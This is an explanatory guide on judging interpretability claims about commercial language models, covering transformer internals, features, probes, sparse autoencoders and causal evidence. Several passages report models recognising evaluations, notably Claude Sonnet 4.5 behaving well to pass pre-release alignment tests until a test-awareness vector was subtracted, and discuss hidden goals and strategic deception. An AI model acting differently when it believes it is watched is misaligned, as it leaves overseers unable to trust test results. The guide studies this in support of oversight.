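# How to evaluate claims of interpreting large commercial language models

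## How a large language model computes, and what researchers try to read in it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. To write a reply, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs the model, picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the model between the input text and the probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as trying to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave as it does, instead of just looking at its outputs.

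Companies now report findings of this kind about models they sell. Two come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often represents a rhyme word internally before it writes the line that ends with that word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 internally represents being tested when its answers don't mention a test. Knowing what researchers can read inside a model helps in judging such findings.

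### One sentence through a transformer

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most people would. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model does this, in enough detail to make the sentence a good example for explaining how the model computes. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

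The text first becomes a row of tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. "Mary" and "John" are one token each. For each token, the model looks up a list of 768 numbers and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the row. These lists, and all the other numbers the model computes while processing the text, are called activations. Parameters are the numbers that were fixed by training and that the model reuses on every text.

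The list at each position is the starting value of what researchers call the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for "multi-layer perceptron"). Each block reads the stream and adds its own result to it:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting list and everything the blocks have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

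Attention is the step that carries information from one position to another. Each attention block in GPT-2 small contains 12 heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across the current token and all earlier ones. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream at the current position. The weights depend on the content at those positions. The head computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from each of the positions it weighs, and the weight is high where the key matches the query.

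In the sentence about the store, three groups of heads are mainly responsible for predicting "Mary". At the second "John", one group puts most of its weight on the first "John" and writes a signal that the name has occurred before. At the last token, "to", another group uses that signal to steer later heads away from "John". The last group, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, then gives "Mary" more weight than "John" (an average of 0.59 on the correct name across many such sentences) and copies "Mary" into the stream at the end of the row.

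The MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the stream's list of numbers, typically to four times its length, which is 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small. It passes each number through a simple function that brings most negative values close to zero, then compresses the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream. The 3,072 values in the middle are the neurons. Wang and colleagues left them out of their explanation. GPT-2 small still did the task well when they disabled any single MLP block other than the first, but it could not do the task at all when they disabled every MLP block after the first. So the MLPs matter to the answer in some way that their explanation does not cover.

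After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score per token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49% and ranked it above the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's score was higher by 3.56 on average. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other (e to the power 3.56).

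Models on sale today are much larger, and some depart from this plan. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from 2026, has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion take part in processing any one token. Moonshot AI lists a width of 7,168 where GPT-2 small has 768. The single running sum is also no longer universal:

- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream several times wider than the list each layer reads, with a learned matrix at every layer that remixes it.
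- *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) describes two other recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, that keep four parallel streams and mix them in proportions that depend on the input.
- In Kimi K3, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), layers can read the streams of earlier layers directly, and 69 of the 93 layers carry a fixed-size state forward in place of ordinary attention.

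The textbook description is still the right place to start. But someone who says they read "the residual stream" of a 2026 model may have had to choose which stream to read, and a method that worked on the older design may need changes to work on the newer one.

### Why having every parameter is not understanding

Moonshot put the full parameters of Kimi K3 online on 27 July 2026, as Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported. Kimi K3 is therefore an open-weight model, which means anyone with enough hardware can run it and record every number it computes. The download doesn't include an explanation of what the numbers are for. People write the training procedure, which produces the parameters. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that the strategies its models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the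 model's developers".

Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting a language model to reverse engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has the machine code and wants readable source code. The comparison is a little generous because, unlike a compiled program, a language model never had readable source code.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and its parameters are public, yet Wang and colleagues had to run a long series of experiments to explain one narrow skill. Their explanation involved 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven groups, and it still failed the hardest test they set for it. Some heads hardly contributed to the answer until the researchers disabled the name movers, and then these backup heads took over the copying. How much a head matters therefore depends on which other heads are running, and nobody can see this just by looking at a list of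 parameters.

Barez and colleagues set two conditions for work to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must examine the model's internals (activations, components or parameters), and it must support causal claims by changing something inside the model and observing the result. A study that only finds a correlation between an activation and a topic meets only the first condition. Many public claims about reading a model's mind rest on correlational or causal evidence, and the people making them don't always specify which.

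### Neurons, features and superposition

Single neurons are the natural place to look for concepts, and sometimes that works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle and hardly anything else. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle visual property shared by cats and cars that would explain this, and concluded that there was none.

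Researchers call neurons with more than one meaning polysemantic. The connections between these neurons are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and no one can study those separately. Lindsey and colleagues write that neurons in language models are typically polysemantic.

The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence for this from very small networks. One network was trained to compress five input properties into two numbers and then recover them. When each property was usually present, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was usually absent, it stored more than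 two, in directions that were not all at right angles to each other.

The scheme works as long as properties seldom occur together, and most concepts are absent from most sentences. An example with five properties shows why this matters. Each property has its own direction, and the directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If one property is present at strength 1, its own direction reads 1, the two neighbouring directions read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two far ones read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the property that is present. If two properties that are not neighbours are present, their own directions read 0.19 each and the absent property between them reads 0.62, so the same procedure removes both present properties and leaves the absent one. With thousands of numbers instead of two, there is room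 for a huge number of directions nearly at right angles, so the interference between any given pair can be far smaller than in this example.

If language models work this way, individual neurons represent mixtures of concepts, and the meaningful unit is a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons or across the numbers of the residual stream. Researchers call this unit a feature. They don't know the directions in advance, so they train a second program to find candidates, which is how learned features came to dominate the field.

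Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each feature separately, and because programs that search for features can return sensible-looking ones even where there is no superposition. In 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons do as well as learned features for some purposes. The word "feature" also lacks a firm definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three in the 2022 paper and did not commit to any of them.

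### What goes into each method, and what comes out

A probe is a classifier that takes an activation and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. It is usually very simple, and researchers train it on activations from labelled examples. If it scores well, the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it.

A feature dictionary converts an activation into a short list of features, with a strength for each. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activation as a fixed vector plus a sum of directions, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to keep both the approximation error and the total strength of the active features small. A person or another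 model names the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

In an intervention, researchers deliberately change an activation while the model processes a prompt, then observe what the model does. Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero or to its average, patching replaces it with its value from a different text, and steering pushes it along a chosen direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats all three as tests of whether something inside the model is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour on a specified range of inputs.

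An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to a model's output for one prompt, and of their effects on each other. The method in *Circuit Tracing* draws the graph from a replacement model, which uses more readable learned features in place of the original model's MLP neurons. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues obtained a graph with a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They treated this path as a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku until they had tested it by intervening on the model itself.

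An activation-to-text tool converts an activation into ordinary sentences. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, one language model writes a description, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. The reward does not require the description to be true, and some descriptions contain plainly false statements about the prompt.

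### A short history

People studied the insides of neural networks well before transformers existed, but the present line of work began with image models. In 2020, after thousands of hours studying neurons, Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of a network and that the connections between them form circuits, small sub-networks that each carry out an understandable step. Elhage and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2021, using transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. The GPT-2 small study followed in 2022, and Wang and colleagues believed it was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. When Anthropic first showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders could extract readable features from a language model, it used a one-layer model with 512 neurons, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability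 Infra at Frontier Scale*. Eight months later Templeton and colleagues did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Frontier models have since passed a trillion parameters.

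## Working out what is claimed and about which model

Before asking whether an interpretability claim is true, a reader has to restate it as something an experiment could contradict and find out which model the researchers used. A headline such as "Researchers find the refusal mechanism in an AI model" could describe very different experiments. The researchers might have trained a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, or they might have changed some activations and found that the model refused more often. A far more demanding experiment would trace, component by component, how the model arrives at a refusal. Wang and colleagues did this kind of tracing for how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence.

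### Five kinds of claim

Most claims about the inside of a model are of one of five kinds. For refusal, they would look like this:

- Decoding: "From layer 20, we can tell whether the model is about to refuse."
- Control: "When we push the activations in this direction, the model refuses more often."
- Mechanism: "These heads and neurons are how the model decides to refuse."
- Whole-model understanding: "We know how the model works, including how it refuses."
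- Safety: "The model will refuse whatever it ought to refuse."

The safety claim doesn't follow from any of the others. Someone could understand a model completely and find that it is dangerous. And good behavior over years of varied use is some evidence that a model is safe, even if nobody has looked inside it.

### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims using the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their main example is also refusal.

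On the first rung, researchers record activations from one layer while the model reads prompts, note which prompts it refuses, and check whether the activations predict the refusals, that is, whether p(refusal | activation) differs from p(refusal). If it does, they can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

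On the second rung, researchers replace the activation with a value they choose and let the rest of the model run as usual. They compare p(refusal | do(activation := new value)) with the ordinary refusal rate, where "do" marks a value that they set rather than observed. If the rates differ, intervening at this point changes how often the model refuses under the conditions they tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the effect may not hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals).

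The third rung concerns a single case. For example, after a jailbreak works on one prompt, we might ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. A correct answer applies to that run of the model and may not hold for any other prompt.

Counterfactual claims, which belong to the third rung, are harder to establish for language models than they look. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues still count patching as second-rung evidence, because its results are usually averages over many prompts and because a counterfactual also requires saying what stays fixed while the activation changes. In GPT-2 small, for example, the effect of removing the name movers depends on whether the backup heads are held fixed, because otherwise those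 heads copy the name instead.

### What the experiment measures, and what else would explain it

Joshi and colleagues borrow the term "estimand" from causal inference for the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. For a decoding claim, it might be the accuracy of a refusal probe on layer 20 across English prompts. For a control claim, it might be the change in the refusal rate when researchers add a particular vector at that layer. Two teams that both say they found "the refusal feature" may have estimated different quantities, in which case their results neither confirm nor contradict each other.

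An equivalence class is a set of explanations that the available evidence can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare it to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

Suppose a model refuses 500 prompts and answers 500 others, and a probe on one layer classifies 96% of them correctly. Suppose also that 480 of the refused prompts mention weapons or drugs, but only 20 of the answered ones do. A probe that detected only those topics would correctly classify 480 prompts in each group, which is also 96%. The accuracy therefore fits the claim that the probe detects refusal and the claim that it detects dangerous topics equally well.

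Intervening on the model may not show whether the probe's direction represents refusal or dangerous topics. Suppose the researchers push the activations along that direction, and the model refuses 80% of the prompts it used to answer. If the direction represents dangerous topics, the push may make the model refuse by giving the later layers the same signal that a question about weapons would. To separate the two explanations, the researchers need prompts on dangerous topics that the model answers, such as history questions about weapons, and prompts on other topics that it refuses, such as requests for a stranger's home address. If the probe predicts refusal for the history questions but not for the address requests, it is detecting dangerous topics rather than refusal.

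The same test results can support more than one label for a feature. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature labelled "honesty" for which the label "formality" would fit equally well if the honest examples in the test set were also the formal ones.

Claims about mechanisms can go beyond the evidence for them. Patching can show that changing a set of components is enough to change a behaviour. Calling that set "the circuit" also implies that the behaviour depends on those components and that no other set would have the same effect. Researchers need further experiments to establish either.

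### How often the wording outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers dated 2021 to 2026. They scored the rung of each claim's method and the rung of its wording separately. "Correlates with" counted as first-rung wording, "causally affects" as second-rung, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as third-rung. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims, typically a patching result described as a mechanism, and two rungs for 12.4%, typically a probe result described as something the model "encodes". The average rate of such overclaiming was highest in circuit discovery papers (64%) and lowest in applied papers (35%). It was no higher in abstracts than in the rest of the text.

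A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the papers, picked out the claims and scored them. People defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning for five example papers, and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then scored all the claims again. All seven agreed on the rung of the wording for only 34% of claims, and the agreement statistic for wording was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. When Opus 4.5 worked from a fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9% of claims, compared with 53.5% in the first scoring.

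The coding rules also make it easier to find gaps. They put a hedged claim ("may encode") on the same rung as an unhedged one. They also put "encodes" on the third rung, although the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers uses "X encodes Y" as its example of a first-rung claim. If people who study this wording use the verb both ways, some of the gaps are probably just habits of speech. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures how a reader could take the wording, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

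Probably between 40% and just over 50% of the claims had this problem. Even 40% is reason enough to look up the method behind any sentence that contains "encodes", "represents" or "the mechanism".

### How much of the model the claim covers

A claim also has a scope. The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt covers one output, and the GPT-2 small circuit covers one sentence pattern. A probe usually reads one layer, and a feature's label describes one direction. Narrow results like these are fine, but people often leave out the restriction when they repeat them. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to write down where a finding applies. A study of English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, for instance, would not cover other languages, larger models or other tasks.

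A tool that turns the list of numbers from one layer at one token position into a sentence describes a tiny part of what the model computed. Kimi K3, for example, has 93 layers, and each produces a list of 7,168 numbers at every position. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 93,000 lists. According to Kimi, the Moonshot brand behind the model, its context window (the most text it can process at once) is one million tokens. Filling it would produce 93 million lists.

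Scope matters most for negative claims. A claim to have found a representation of being tested can rest on one layer and a few prompts, but the claim that a model has no hidden goal covers every layer and every possible prompt. A failed search for a hidden goal supports that claim only for the layers and prompts that were searched.

It helps to restate a control claim as "in this model, on these prompts, changing this activation changed this measurement by this much, compared with this control condition". For a decoding claim, the part about changing an activation becomes "this probe predicted this property with this accuracy". If a press release or system card doesn't give these details, nobody can test the claim yet.

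### Which model the researchers studied

The first thing to establish is which model the claim is about. This is easy to get wrong because the company that publishes a finding may not have made the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) was published on Anthropic's alignment blog, but its lead example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The neuron adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A reader who saw "Anthropic finds" in a headline would naturally assume the finding was about Claude.

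Sometimes a claim covers many models, but a figure people quote to support it comes from only one. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons "in models up to trillions of parameters". As inneratom-ai pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the companion technical paper's figures for how few neurons a model needs all come from one open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. This doesn't refute the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis and also discusses other models, but those figures are evidence about a single model.

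The table lists the kinds of model that appear in interpretability research, with an example of each.

| Kind of model | Example | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | The network that compresses five properties into two numbers | 15 |
| Small research model | GPT-2 small | about 124 million |
| Mid-sized open-weight model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion |
| Very large open-weight model | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion |
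| A company's small production model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | unpublished |
| A company's flagship | Claude Opus 4.6 | unpublished |
| Unreleased model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its audit before release | unpublished |

Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't place the last three rows on the same scale as the first four. Lindsey and colleagues call Claude 3.5 Haiku Anthropic's "lightweight production model", so their findings are about a product people used, but not about the larger Claude models Anthropic sold at the same time. Another question for unreleased models is whether the version researchers examined is the same one customers later got.

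### What changes with size

Bigger models use more neurons for each token, even when they use a smaller share of them. inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous group, tested 23 open-weight models by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 21.5% in the largest (27 billion), but the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000, nearly eight times as many as GPT-2 small has in total. The number rose much less in some other families, such as IBM's Granite (1.4-fold, though over a narrower range of sizes). A claim that a large model uses only a small fraction of its neurons can therefore be true even if a person would have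 to read more neurons than in a smaller model.

Many large models are also mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one big one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's K3 has 896 experts and uses about 16 of them per token, or less than 2%. An experiment on a handful of prompts may never run most of the experts, so it can't rule anything out about them. The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seem to respond to an unusually narrow range of tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, they grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so the grouping accounted for much of the effect. They had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

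Many current models also write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and some work for hours with other programs. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with such behaviour. One reason is that the model picks each token partly at random and then takes it as input. The usual methods trace influence through a single pass of calculation and can't trace it in the same way through a random choice. An explanation of one token also covers only a small part of the reasoning behind an answer that took 10,000 tokens to reach.

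Large models are also expensive to study. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of Kimi K3 takes up about 5.56 terabytes, which would fill about 70 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each before the model had processed any text. Few groups can afford to run a model of that size repeatedly with different parts changed, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small.

### When a finding carries over to another model

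Researchers have developed their methods mostly on small models, so a claim about a commercial model often assumes that findings from small models also hold in large ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) was an early test of this assumption. It examined Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. It studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how it gets from identifying the right answer to producing the right letter.

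The methods worked at this size. By calculating how much each component added to the score of the correct letter, looking at where the heads attended, and patching activations, the researchers found a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the answer. Some of the heads seemed to use a feature representing "Nth item in a list". When the researchers tested this explanation on more varied inputs, including questions with random labels instead of the usual letters, it was only partly right. So it was easier to scale up the methods than to find an explanation that still held when the format changed. By 2025 Lindsey and colleagues were drawing attribution graphs for a commercial model, but each graph still covered only one prompt.

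Even the idea of the "same" mechanism in two models needs a definition. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the third head in layer five to do the same job in two models, even if both learned from the same data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

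- they do the same job
- they appear at the same stage of training
- they sit at a similar depth
- they connect to other parts in the same way
- they occupy a similar region in the space of parameters or activations

Trott tested the second and third on a very simple component, the attention head that looks back at the previous token. For each head, he averaged the weight it gave to the token just before the current one:

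R = (1 / (n − 1)) × the sum, for i from 2 to n, of A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the one before it. If a head gives weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 to the previous token in a four-token sentence, its score is 0.8. Trott calculated this score for Pythia, a family of open models made for research. He used models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training, with nine versions of each size that started from different random parameters.

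Strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, in models of every size, though it appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger in larger models. The position of the heads varied much more than the timing, especially between sizes. The result supports a claim such as "models of this family develop a head that attends to the previous token" much better than a claim about where to find that head.

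This evidence is encouraging, but the case is an easy one, because nearly any language model would benefit from tracking the previous token. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, which he notes is not enough to establish what they do. His models all belonged to one family and were trained on the same data, and the largest had about 1/7,000 as many parameters as Kimi K3. The study gives no evidence that something as complicated as deception would work the same way in two companies' products. When a company says that a finding from a small model "also applies" to its flagship, readers can ask which of Trott's five correspondences it has checked in the flagship.

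### What would count as interpreting a frontier model

Researchers disagree about what to aim for with the most capable models. Some want to reverse engineer the models completely, while others want tools that solve a measurable problem, however incomplete their understanding of the model. These are two of the six research orientations in Barez and colleagues' survey, and they lead to very different claims.

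In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI giving his own opinion, argues for the ambitious goal of fully understanding models. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment provides a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. Full understanding would be like switching to a debugger, which quickly reveals assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working, including in models quite unlike today's.

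Gao acknowledges that this is a long way off. The strictest tests he describes replace parts of the model's computation with what the explanation predicts, then check whether the model still performs as well. He says every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He does report some progress. His team can explain behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, whereas the heads in the GPT-2 small circuit, which performs a task of roughly similar complexity, have more than 1,600 channels in total. But his team did this in new models trained from scratch to be easier to read, and he hopes the approach will extend to existing ones.

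A reader who replied to Gao's essay doubted that the goal is achievable. The reader argued that a large model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one question about the model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in it invalidates the answer. This seems right if "full understanding" means certainty. It is a weaker objection to the hope that explanations can become much more reliable than they are now, although the reader thought even this would be hard because models compensate for disabled parts.

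Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind once pursued complete reverse engineering but gave it up as their main goal, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction a year later. The DeepMind team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a goal nobody can test directly yet. For example, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to find it. Predicting the effect of a particular intervention also counts. The team holds studies of toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that larger models don't share.

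Their best argument is a case where partial understanding of a model, far short of a full account, was enough to show that a test result was misleading. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, which they had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

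A method can pass a proxy task for the wrong reason. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly admits to lying, which would do very well on a badly designed test but miss strategic deception. In reply to the pragmatic position, Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the proxy task but fail at the goal. That requires saying which explanations remain, so even people who want only a useful tool have to ask what it detects. The ambitious side has a similar problem, because several different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour.

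Restated, the Sonnet 4.5 result is that subtracting one vector from a pre-release version of the model raised its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests from 0% to roughly 8%. This is second-rung evidence. One explanation is that the model's awareness of being tested had been masking misbehaviour. Another is that the vector also contained something related to misalignment, and subtracting that caused the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues raise this second possibility but don't think it is what happened. Researchers could check by subtracting the same vector in situations the model doesn't recognise as tests. If misbehaviour increased just as much there, the second explanation would become much more likely.

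## Measuring how much of a model a feature dictionary captures

When a company announces that it has found concepts inside a model, it often means features in a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. Such a dictionary only approximates the model's activations, and analyzing its features can't recover what it leaves out. Researchers measure how much is missing in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same dictionary. For example, OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on one scale and 10% on another.

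### From an activation to features and back

A sparse autoencoder starts from the activation x at one layer and one token position. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a list of learned numbers for feature i, as long as x itself. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The learned constant b_i shifts the total up or down, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

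x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

Each d_i is a feature's direction, c is a fixed list of numbers, and F is the number of features, which is usually many times the length of x. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet to make this quantity small on average:

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The penalty includes the lengths ‖d_i‖ because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

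The researchers choose λ, which sets how much error they will accept for a shorter list of features. There is no known right value. The penalty also distorts the strengths. If an activation consists of one feature at strength 5, with a direction of length 1 and λ = 1, the correct strength gives a loss of 5 (no error, penalty 5). A strength of 4.5 gives a loss of only 4.75 (squared error 0.25, penalty 4.5), so training produces a strength that is too low. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harmed their results.

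Later designs mostly avoid the problem. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the k largest feature strengths, set the rest to zero and trained on reconstruction error alone. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

### What the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained

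Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Variance explained compares the dictionary with a very crude guess:

variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / squared error of always guessing the average activation)

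A score of 65% means the squared error was 35% as large as it would be from giving the same answer every time.

Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens. By that definition, 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the dictionary of 4 million and 65% in the dictionary of 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million working features. It was about eight times the size of the middle one but had only a little over four times as many working features.

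The researchers also looked for concepts that the model clearly had and the dictionary might not. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked. For each borough, they gave the model a prompt about it, took the five most active features on the last token, had Sonnet describe what those features respond to, and had a person judge whether any description singled out the borough. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. (A borough feature that ranked sixth would have counted as missing, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.)

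Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often people write about it. Frequently mentioned chemical elements nearly always had one, while rarely mentioned elements mostly didn't. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. A concept without its own feature may still be captured in the reconstruction by a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and one for New York State would together pick out New York City, though someone searching the dictionary for a New York City feature wouldn't find one.

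Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude short of all the features, even in that one layer, and that extracting every feature from every layer with their method would take much more computing than training Claude had. They trained the dictionaries on ordinary text without any chat transcripts, although people used the model through chat. This may matter less than it seems, because the features responded sensibly to images, which were also absent from the dictionaries' training data. They also suspected that the model spreads some features across several layers, in which case a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of them. And they had no ground truth, because nobody has a list of the concepts Claude uses.

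### Why 97% can be a bad score

Variance explained measures how closely the dictionary's reconstructions match the original activations. For a more relevant test, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token.

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.3 to about 10%.

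Take a made-up model whose normal loss is 2.0. Its loss rises to 2.3 with the dictionary inserted and to 12 when researchers set the whole layer to zero. Many papers convert such numbers into "loss recovered":

(12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 97%

This near-perfect score is measured against a badly damaged model with a loss of 12. A program that gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5. Almost anything scores well against the damaged model because its predictions are worse than uniform guessing.

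Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale. They asked how much computing it would take to train a language model from scratch that is only as good as the damaged one. Loss falls with training compute along a fairly regular curve, and for the made-up model we can assume this one:

loss = 1.7 + A / compute^0.154

The 1.7 is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute is used in training, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant that cancels out. The normal model's loss is 0.3 above the irreducible loss, and with the dictionary inserted it is 0.6 above. This gap doubles when training compute falls by a factor of 2^(1/0.154), or about 90. So inserting the dictionary that "recovers 97%" raises the model's loss to that of a model trained with about one ninetieth of the compute.

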